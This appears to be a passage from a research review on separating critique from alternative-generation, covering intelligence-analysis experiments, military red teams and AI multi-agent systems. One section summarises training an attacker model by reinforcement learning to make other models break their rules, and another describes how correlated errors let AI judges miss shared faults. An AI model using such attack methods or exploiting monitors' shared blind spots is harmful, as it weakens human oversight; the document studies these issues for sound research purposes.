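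People mostly erred by giving evidence for their favoured answer more weight than equally strong evidence against it. They seldom mistook opposing evidence for support. A critic that only points out that some evidence contradicts the favoured answer may therefore tell the judge something she already knows. She may need help judging how much that evidence should count.

Dhami and colleagues tested ACH on a problem with a correct answer. Fifty British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how common each tribe was, which of 12 attributes the man had, and how common each attribute was in each tribe. Half, chosen at random, had just taken a half-day course in ACH and had to use it. The others could use any method they liked.

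| What analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how useful each item of evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether changed assumptions would alter the conclusion | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the information about how common each tribe was | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier ratings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

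The last two rows leave out analysts in the second group whose work did not allow the comparison. The difference in accuracy, 36 percent against 33 percent, could easily be chance, because with groups this small the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 24 percentage points to a gain of about 29.

ACH improved some parts of the process but not the final answer, and the third row suggests why. By Bayes' rule, the man had a 46 percent chance of belonging to the Conda, who made up 30 percent of the population, and an 8 percent chance of belonging to the Acanda, who made up 5 percent. The evidence multiplied both chances by about 1.5, so it fitted both tribes about equally well. An analyst who ignored the tribes' sizes would have had no good reason to prefer the Conda, the right answer, to the Acanda, the rarest tribe.

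The same analysts also gave each tribe a probability, and the four probabilities should have added up to 1. They added up to 1.77 on average with ACH and 1.54 without it. The average error for each tribe was 0.26 with ACH, 0.21 without it and 0.33 for random numbers. ACH users did worse on both measures, but neither difference was statistically significant. They were much better at rating how useful each item of evidence was, with a correlation of 0.68 between their ratings and the true values, compared with 0.17 in the other group. However, ACH users who rated the evidence better did not give noticeably more accurate probabilities.

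Adjusting the analysts' probabilities to add up to 1 worked better than the technique. For example, if an analyst gives four hypotheses probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which total 1.2, subtracting 0.05 from each gives the closest set that adds up to 1. Adjusting every analyst's answers cut the average error by 35 percent, from 0.23 to 0.15, and then averaging all 50 analysts lowered it to 0.09. Averaging reduced the error of random numbers by a similar amount, so the second improvement does not show that the group had any special insight. A developer could apply both corrections to an AI judge's probabilities with almost no extra work.

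Defenders could object that analysts seldom receive exact percentages. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) therefore used vaguer evidence. The 227 participants, who were Canadians with university degrees and not analysts, judged in each of six cases whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence included a background check that made one conclusion "likely" and informants graded for reliability.

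Without exact percentages there was no correct answer to compare with, so Karvetski and Mandel tested whether people's judgements were consistent. The six cases formed three pairs that were identical except that the two hypotheses had swapped places. Someone who gave "gang member" 0.7 in one case should have given "street artist" 0.7 in the matching one. On average, the matching answers differed by 0.22 with ACH and 0.18 without it, a gap on the edge of statistical significance. ACH did not bring people's probabilities closer to adding up to 1 or to following Bayes' rule.

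ACH users also gave weight to uninformative evidence. If an informant is as likely to be wrong as right, his claim that the suspect is a gang member favours neither hypothesis. Yet such claims influenced the matrix about a third as much as claims that participants considered certain. People seem to have rated whether a statement matched a hypothesis without considering whether the statement was reliable. An AI critic that fills in a matrix for a judge could make the same mistake, and the judge might not notice it because they would see only the scores.

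Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment with three hypotheses, in which mock analysts gave probabilities before and after using ACH. Their averaged judgements were more accurate before they used it. Participants tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as separate pieces of evidence, like treating two alerts from the same faulty sensor as independent confirmation, and pointing out the correlation made this mistake more common.

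The layout of the matrix may also cause problems. In a later experiment, 161 staff and students at a British university compared two hypotheses using 12 items of evidence, each already labelled as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. Some saw the standard ACH layout, with hypotheses in columns, some saw them in rows, and some read a paragraph about each hypothesis. Most people who saw hypotheses in rows chose the answer that takes contrary evidence into account. Most people in the other two groups chose the answer that had more support but also more evidence against it. The experiment tested only the method's layout.

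In a companion experiment, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, all shown the standard layout, worked on similar problems. Two thirds weighed evidence on both sides, 19 percent relied only on supporting evidence and 15 percent relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. When the researchers changed how credible the evidence was, 98 percent of those who weighed both sides changed their answer as they should have. Only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence did so, but that group had just nine people. If most analysts already weigh both sides, a rule to ignore supporting evidence could make their judgements worse.

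### Tests that supplied the hypotheses

Lehner and colleagues gave participants three hypotheses, Dhami and colleagues gave them four, and Karvetski and Mandel gave them two, as did the experiments on layout. Participants only had to compare the hypotheses, so these experiments tested error-finding and the weighing of evidence. Dhami and colleagues report that 23 of 25 ACH users identified all the hypotheses, but these users were copying four tribe names from the instructions. The results give good reason to doubt ACH's scoring, but they don't show whether its first step helps anyone think of a missing explanation.

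Dhami and colleagues mention one small set of experiments that counted new hypotheses. In work published in 2012 and 2013, Kretz and colleagues studied 27 junior engineers who used one of three techniques: ACH, drawing links between people and events, or extracting and weighting information. ACH users did not consistently produce more hypotheses, but there were too few participants for statistical tests. Some people in the comparison groups also knew ACH and may have used it. The number of hypotheses is also only a rough guide to a technique's value, because one correct hypothesis is worth more than many poor ones.

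Prompting people to criticize their own arguments might help them consider more possibilities. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment with 20 students, some of whom used ordinary ACH while others used a version that asked them to state their premises and answer critical questions about their argument. The second group explored possibilities more completely and stated more of their assumptions. Dhami and colleagues note that it is unclear whether this would make conclusions more accurate.

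A better test would give analysts the evidence from a past case with a known cause and no list of hypotheses. Some would work however they liked, some would list hypotheses before evaluating any, and some would use the full matrix. Researchers would record the list's coverage, meaning how often it included the right explanation, and how often the analyst chose that explanation. The choices would show whether the matrix helps people recognise the right answer or leads them to reject it.

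### Defenders' replies and everyday use

One defense of structured techniques, made by Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson, is that it is reasonable to use a technique that targets a proven flaw in human thinking and appears to correct it. This was a sensible reason to try ACH before anyone had tested it. But the tribe experiment shows that a technique can correct one fault and introduce another, since ACH users paid more attention to the usefulness of the evidence and less to how common the tribes were.

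Another reply is that people in the experiments did not really use ACH. Only five of the 25 trained analysts counted only contrary evidence, as instructed, and 19 combined evidence for and against each hypothesis. Dhami and colleagues think the analysts' own approach was better because it used all the information. They also note that British defence intelligence had changed the method in its handbook, so that analysts judge how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true and add up all the scores. Judging likelihood in this way is closer to Bayes' rule. An agency that adopts ACH will probably get something like the version the trained analysts used, whatever the pure form might achieve.

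Heuer also expected ACH to help groups, because a shared matrix shows exactly where people disagree. An experiment with nine groups of three students found confirmation bias in every group, and more in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. All nine groups used ACH, so the experiment could not show whether ACH helped or hurt.

Artner and colleagues report that defenders of structured techniques also value them for making an analyst's reasoning visible to colleagues and readers. Many analysts complain that the techniques take too much time. Supporters answer that using them early can save time in editing and in reaching agreement with other offices. Visible reasoning could help a judge find the step she doubts, even if it doesn't make the first answer more accurate. The experiments on ACH did not test this, since nobody reviewed the analysts' matrices before the analysts gave their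 answers.

To see how agencies use the techniques, Artner and colleagues read 63 finished papers.

| Papers | Number reviewed | Number that openly used a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

Of the 63 papers, 18 (29 percent) openly used a structured technique. Ten of the 18 presented alternative scenarios, so the most common technique was one that generates alternatives. None presented a matrix from ACH, the technique that researchers have tested most. Analysts may have used ACH without mentioning it, although most of the CIA papers described their research methods.

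Papers that used the techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes. Papers that did not use them usually predicted that current trends would continue, without questioning the assumptions behind that prediction. But analysts chose when to use the techniques, and they did so mainly for broad questions about the future, which have several possible answers. The reviewers also judged quality by reading the papers and did not check whether the predictions came true. Artner and colleagues offer the comparison as a pilot for a larger study.

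Artner and colleagues distinguish "mysteries", which are future events that nobody can yet know, from "puzzles", which are factual questions that enough evidence would answer. All the papers that used structured techniques dealt mainly with mysteries. Having several scenarios for a mystery can be useful in itself because it helps people prepare for more than one outcome. An outage is a puzzle, however, so an engineer who receives three well-written scenarios still has to find the actual cause.

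The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in two experiments that developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson replied that intelligence agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which one will happen. That defense would not apply to a critic whose job is to name the most probable cause of an outage.

### Military red teams and the premortem

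Military planners use "red team" more broadly than the CIA does, to mean a group that challenges its own side's plans and assumptions. The UK Ministry of Defence's red-teaming guide divides this work into three phases. In the diagnostic phase, the team checks the information and assumptions behind a plan. In the creative phase, it looks for other ways to understand or solve the problem, and in the challenge phase it tests the proposed solution. The phases resemble the CIA's three groups of techniques, but they are done in order, and the same team carries out all three.

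The US Army's red-team handbook collects tools for thinking critically, understanding other cultures and preventing groupthink, the tendency of groups to agree too quickly. In one exercise, people write down their ideas alone, then discuss them in pairs, in fours and finally as a whole group. This gives unusual ideas a chance to be heard before the most senior person speaks. A planning staff, like the students choosing a pilot, may include one person who knows the decisive fact, and the exercise makes the others more likely to hear it.

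Both handbooks separate the red team from the people who wrote the plan, but they don't assign error-finding and alternative-generating to different people within the team. The AI equivalent would be one critic, separate from the proposer, with different instructions at different stages. A developer could give it the evidence and ask for possible causes before showing it the proposer's diagnosis. That order may matter because in Elasky and colleagues' puzzle experiments, critics that endorsed wrong answers had usually accepted the proposer's way of seeing the problem.

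The premortem, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein popularized, uses one question to find errors and generate alternatives. Before carrying out a plan, team members imagine that the plan has already failed and each write down reasons for the failure. They then share their reasons and revise the plan. For example, an engineer who blames a memory leak for a service failure could imagine that she has fixed the leak and the service has failed again. A reason such as "the certificate had expired" is both an objection to her diagnosis and an alternative to it.

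Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) studied the idea behind the premortem by asking people to explain events that were either certain or only possible, and set either in the past or in the future. People gave more reasons when they treated the outcome as certain. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference by itself. This finding supports telling a team that the plan has failed instead of asking whether it might fail. The experiments counted and classified the reasons but did not check whether they were correct, so they don't show that a premortem finds the true cause of a failure more often.

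Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the full premortem technique on a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Some participants did a premortem, while others gave an ordinary critique, listed pros and cons, or listed only cons. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than the other methods. This is useful if people start out too confident, but a method that lowers confidence in good and bad plans equally would not help people choose between them. To test for this, the researchers would have needed several plans of known quality.

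Very little controlled evidence exists on red teams as a whole. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on single techniques or on dissent in small groups. Real plans are hard to compare, many are secret, and when a plan changes after a red team's criticism, researchers can't observe what would have happened without the change. An experiment could avoid some of these problems by planting known faults in exercise plans, leaving a better option out of some of them, and randomly assigning the plans to planning staffs with and without a red team. Counting the faults found and the options recovered separately would show how well red teams find errors and how well they generate alternatives.

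## AI systems that give the two jobs to different agents

Some AI systems have one agent propose hypotheses and another look for faults in them. An agent is a language model with its own instructions, so two agents can be the same model under two prompts. To show that this split helps, developers would have to compare the system with a version that lacks one of the roles, or with a single agent given the same amount of computing. Extra computing often improves answers by itself, so a system with many agents may beat a single agent even if dividing the roles doesn't help.

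### A panel of simulated doctors

Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, MAI-DxO, works on open questions, with no list of possible diagnoses to choose from. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step investigations. The system starts with a few sentences about a patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Another model holds the full case file and reveals only what the system asks for.

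A single language model plays five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most probable diagnoses and updates their probabilities after every finding. Dr. Challenger points out evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. The other three doctors choose tests, control costs and check the panel's output for mistakes.

One published transcript concerns a 63-year-old woman who was breathless and swollen, with thickened tissue around her heart, kidneys and large blood vessels. After three rounds of questions, the panel ranked IgG4-related disease (an immune disorder) first, Erdheim-Chester disease (a rare blood-cell disorder) second and lymphoma third. Dr. Challenger noted that bone involvement would favour Erdheim-Chester disease, but accepted that a blood test for IgG4 was quicker and cheaper. The IgG4 level was normal, so Erdheim-Chester disease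 moved to the top. The panel then ordered a biopsy, a genetic test and X-rays of the leg bones. All three supported Erdheim-Chester disease, which was the correct diagnosis.

In this case, the right diagnosis was already second on the list, and Dr. Challenger said what evidence would move it up rather than adding another diagnosis. Much of the evidence was also invented. When a published case lacks a test, the model with the case file, which includes the diagnosis, makes up a plausible result. Here it made up the IgG4 level, the biopsy and the X-rays. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies found none that gave a diagnosis away, but invented results may still fit the right answer more neatly than real ones would.

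In another case, considering an alternative early led the panel to the correct diagnosis. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis suggested that the patient might have been exposed to a toxin in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer, the patient admitted drinking it, and the correct diagnosis cost $795.

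| System, all using o3 | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a spending limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, with one final answer | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel without a limit solved about ten more cases than o3 alone. This gain was not statistically significant, but the savings were. Weaker models gained more from the panel. After reading cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed, Nori and colleagues credited Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger with making the panel more likely to look for contrary evidence and change course.

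However, none of the tested versions of the panel leaves out either role. They differ in budget, in whether the panel may order tests, and in how many panels run. The model alone had a short prompt that did not ask it to list alternatives, seek contrary evidence or save money. A single agent given those instructions might have done as well as the panel, so the result does not show that splitting the roles helps.

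Nori and colleagues did not use the same amount of computing for each system either, and the last row of the table suggests this matters. Running several panels and choosing among their answers added 3.6 points, slightly more than the 3.3 points a single panel had added to o3. Part of the 3.6-point gain may come from the extra tests the panels ordered, but none comes from dividing the work between a proposer and a challenger, since every panel already did that.

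A newer version of Microsoft's diagnostic system, DxO, appeared in the journal Science in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it was right in 83 percent of the complex cases and 80 percent of a separate set of emergency cases. All the cases were simulated, and Microsoft plans a hospital study. Begeek's *DxO : l'IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026) reports that general practitioners were right in 36 percent of the complex cases. It also reports that the system's results depend heavily on the underlying model and that its gains are limited in emergencies. Comparing the system with doctors does not show how much of its accuracy comes from the roles and how much from the model.

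### Google's Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist gives the two jobs to separate agents and applies them to questions that nobody has answered yet. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, built all the agents on Gemini 2.0. A scientist states a research goal, and the system works through it in a repeating cycle:

1. The Generation agent reads the literature and writes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts.
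2. The Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. A quick review removes obviously bad ones, a fuller review searches the literature, and a deeper one breaks the hypothesis into assumptions and checks each separately.
3. The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and gives each an Elo rating, a score from chess that rises with every win.
4. The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or deliberately departing from the best ones. The originals stay in the tournament, so a bad revision does not replace a good idea.
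5. The Meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' prompts.

The two agents' jobs partly overlap. The Generation agent criticises ideas during its simulated debates, and the Reflection agent also checks whether a hypothesis explains known results better than existing explanations do.

In one test, the researchers asked Co-Scientist for drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, but that nobody had tried against it, even in the laboratory. Experts chose three from its ranked list, including KIRA6, which blocks a protein called IRE1α. In its own review, Co-Scientist noted that other researchers had explored this protein as a target in the disease, though not with this drug, and rated the idea as moderately novel.

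In laboratory tests, KIRA6 halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, while it took 180 nanomolar to do the same to cells without the disease. The other three leukaemia lines required 144, 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so two of the four were less sensitive to the drug than the comparison cells. These results make KIRA6 a lead for one type of leukaemia. The other two drugs had little effect on the cell line for which Gottweis and colleagues report results. Since all three drugs came from Co-Scientist, the test can't show whether a single model would have suggested worse ones.

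Experts also ranked Co-Scientist's answers against those of three single models on 11 research goals. Its average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best and four equally good systems would each average 2.5. In Co-Scientist's own tournament, its ratings rose the longer it ran and eventually passed those of the single models. But two newer reasoning models, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive while using far less computing. With as much computing as Co-Scientist, they might have matched or passed it.

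Gottweis and colleagues tested several parts of the system separately. They gave the Reflection agent 200 ideas from published papers, which a good reviewer should recognise as already known. The agent's average novelty score for these ideas was 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one. The role and the model stayed the same, so the improvement came from giving the reviewer more information.

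Search did much less to improve the agent's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On difficult science questions, the chance that it scored a correct hypothesis above an incorrect one rose from 64.3 to 65.1 percent (guessing would give 50 percent).

The test of the Evolution agent comes closest to removing a role. The best directly written hypothesis was correct on 70.9 percent of questions and the best revised one on 75.4 percent, a gain with a 95 percent confidence interval of −2 to 11 points. The test covered only the 134 of 150 questions on which a revised hypothesis had come first in the tournament, and producing the revised hypotheses took more computing.

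The system's results do not show that separating generation from review helps, although Gottweis and colleagues regard them as support for the multi-agent design. No reported test evaluated the final hypotheses with the Reflection agent removed, or compared the system with a single agent given equal computing power.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) compares Co-Scientist with Robin, a later system for experimental biology from the research organisation FutureHouse. Robin divides the work differently, by source of information, with agents for searching the literature and for analysing data.

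*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compares a single model call with several agent systems, including a pipeline modelled on Co-Scientist that generates, reviews and ranks hypotheses before writing a proposal. The paper concludes that research agents narrow exploration, so a separate generating stage does not guarantee a wide search. The pipelines also used much more computation than the single call, which could explain any advantage they showed.

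In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), a single agent both proposed and tested hypotheses. It proposed 10 to 20 per task and gave each a probability before testing them. The hypotheses it had initially rated highly survived. The paper offers two possible explanations: the agent rated only good hypotheses highly, or its tests of the ones it favoured were not severe enough. An independent tester could help distinguish between these explanations, provided it didn't favour the same hypotheses.

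### One reward for variety and success

In automated red-teaming, an attacker model writes prompts meant to make another model break its rules. Developers want attacks that work and differ from one another, but these two aims are in tension here too. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) split the task in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. A language model first writes many different goals, each with its own test of success. Reinforcement learning then trains the attacker to pursue whichever goal it receives.

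The table shows how the reward affected the results. The diversity score compares the attacks' embeddings and is higher when they differ more.

| What the attacker's training rewarded | Diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prompt only) | 0.24 | 1% |
| Breaking any rule | 0.02 | 96% |
| Breaking any rule, with bonuses for novelty | 0.08 | 69% |
| Meeting the assigned goal, breaking any rule and staying close to an example | 0.11 | 89% |
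| The same, plus differing from its own earlier attempts | 0.15 | 86% |

When the attacker's only aim was to break a rule, it found something that worked and repeated it almost word for word. Adding novelty bonuses to the same general reward restored some variety, but the success rate differed widely between training runs. Goal-specific rewards did better on both measures.

Even so, the attacker rarely met its assigned goals, succeeding 15 percent of the time in the fourth version in the table and 3 percent in the last. Beutel and colleagues explain that it often optimized the general reward and neglected the specific one. Their training averaged the two, so an attack that fully breaks some rule but misses its goal scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, while one that scores 0.4 on both gets only 0.4. Multiplying the scores would reverse the order, giving 0 and 0.16. Beutel and colleagues did multiply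 the main parts of the overall reward, to keep the attacker from neglecting any of them, but not these two measures of success.

In a second task, meeting the assigned goal was the only measure of success. After training, diversity was 0.21, close to the 0.23 before it, and the success rate had risen from 2 to 32 percent. A critic rewarded for the average of "new" and "correct" could likewise learn to produce hypotheses that are only one of the two. Multiplying the scores instead would give no reward to a new hypothesis that is false.

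These comparisons are evidence for using separate rewards, but not for using separate agents, because no version let the attacker both write its own goals and earn the same goal-specific rewards. The versions probably also used different amounts of computing, since the last one in the table made five attempts at each training example.

### Why two roles can share a blind spot

One model plays all of MAI-DxO's doctors, and Co-Scientist's agents come from one model family. Giving each role a different prompt changes what a model looks for but doesn't add to its knowledge, so the roles in each system are likely to overlook the same things.

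*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures how similar two models' mistakes are. The simplest version of its measure is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two models count as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of questions. If they actually agree on 91 percent, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

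In one study, nine judge models graded the answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. Every judge tended to give higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as right, compared with 67 percent for a more accurate Llama model. The study measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, and its results are correlational. But they suggest that a critic will be too lenient with a proposer that makes similar mistakes.

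Newer models share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and calculated how many independent judges each group of models was equivalent to. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, that number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
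|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, with two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models in the second row come from different companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding small open models made the group's judgments more independent but did not improve on the three models' vote.

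Changing the prompt did not help either. Half of the ten judges in the first row compared the responses directly, and half scored each response first. Judges with different prompts shared as many errors as judges with the same prompt. But all ten had to give the same kind of verdict, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from using prompts to give judges different jobs.

Other studies have also found that AI models tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made errors on the same cases, and that more capable versions did too.

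If a proposer and a critic each overlook the true cause of an outage in 20 percent of cases, both miss it in 4 percent of cases when their errors are independent. That rises to 13 percent when their errors have a correlation of 0.56, as the leading judges' errors do. The engineer might not notice these joint misses because, according to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, a shared error that is internally consistent leaves no contradiction to detect.

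Giving the critic different information may help more than giving it a different prompt. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a judge that failed to flag a bad answer until it also saw three relevant source passages. Co-Scientist's reviewer also improved when it gained a search tool. An engineer could let the critic read the server logs and certificate records, even if the proposer worked from a summary.

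### Which agent goes first

An alternative-generating critic that works before seeing the proposer's answer cannot be influenced by it, but may spend much of its effort producing the same answer again. Showing the critic the answer first lets it avoid this repetition, but it may then adopt the proposer's way of seeing the problem, as many critics did in Elasky and colleagues' puzzle experiments.

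Suppose a critic that hasn't seen the proposer's diagnosis repeats it in half of its suggestions and names the true cause in 5 percent. Twenty independent suggestions would include the true cause 64 percent of the time. If the critic sees the diagnosis and simply avoids it, 10 percent of its suggestions name the true cause, and the chance that twenty include it rises to 88 percent. But if seeing the diagnosis draws the critic towards similar causes, and only 2 percent of its suggestions name the true one, that chance falls to 33 percent.

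Beutel and colleagues showed attackers their earlier attempts and asked for something different. Attackers that had been rewarded in training for differing from earlier attempts became more varied over ten attempts, while the others did not, despite receiving the same request. Telling an ordinary model to avoid the proposer's answer may therefore change the wording more than the idea.

The systems in this section generate alternatives both before and after there is an answer to criticize. In MAI-DxO, Dr. Hypothesis starts by listing diagnoses, and Dr. Challenger responds to the list. After choosing a diagnosis, MAI-DxO also checks whether it has considered all the relevant alternatives. In the case of the breathless woman, it repeated its answer without adding any. Co-Scientist's Generation agent starts from the research goal and later reads existing hypotheses to find unexplored areas. None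 of the three papers compares the two orders.

A developer who doesn't know which effect is stronger can have the alternative-generating critic produce one batch of hypotheses before it sees the answer and another afterwards. The error-finding critic should run after both batches, so that it can test the new hypotheses as well as the original answer.

### Computing, reading time and a fair comparison

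More roles use more computing, but in diagnosis the added expense is small. MAI-DxO uses about $0.15 of computing per case, while the medical tests cost thousands of dollars. In the hand-sanitizer case, one early suggestion saved $2,636. An engineer's time during an outage also costs far more than a few extra model calls.

The amount a judge can read is a tighter limit. MAI-DxO keeps three diagnoses on its list, and in the published transcript each doctor contributes only a sentence or two per round. Co-Scientist generates far more than anyone could read and relies on its tournament to choose. For one of the leukaemia experiments, experts needed less than an hour to set the goal and about three hours to review the results. In another of the experiments, experts received a list of 30 drugs, and a three-hour review would allow six minutes per drug.

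Such a short list can leave out the right hypothesis if the ranking is unreliable. Suppose a system ranked ten hypotheses, one of them right, by review scores as reliable as the Reflection agent's on science questions. Each wrong hypothesis would have about a 35 percent chance of scoring above the right one, so the right one would rank about fourth on average (1 + 9 × 0.35 = 4.15). A judge who read only the top three would often miss it. Extra computing may therefore be more useful for checking hypotheses than for producing more of them.

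A fair test of the split would use the same model, search tools, total computing and length of text for the judge in every version. One version would keep both roles. A second would drop the challenger and use its computing to generate more hypotheses, and a third would drop the separate generator and use its computing for checking. A fourth would give the same total computing to a single agent, which would either do both jobs in one prompt or make several independent attempts and combine the best answers. The test would record how often the right hypothesis appears and how often the system finally chooses it, to show which role a change had helped.

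Such a test would be cheap for MAI-DxO. Running all 304 cases without Dr. Challenger would cost about $46 at $0.15 per case, plus the cost of the models that answer MAI-DxO's questions and grade its diagnoses. One run might be too small to detect a three-point difference, but ten would cost less than $500 at that rate.
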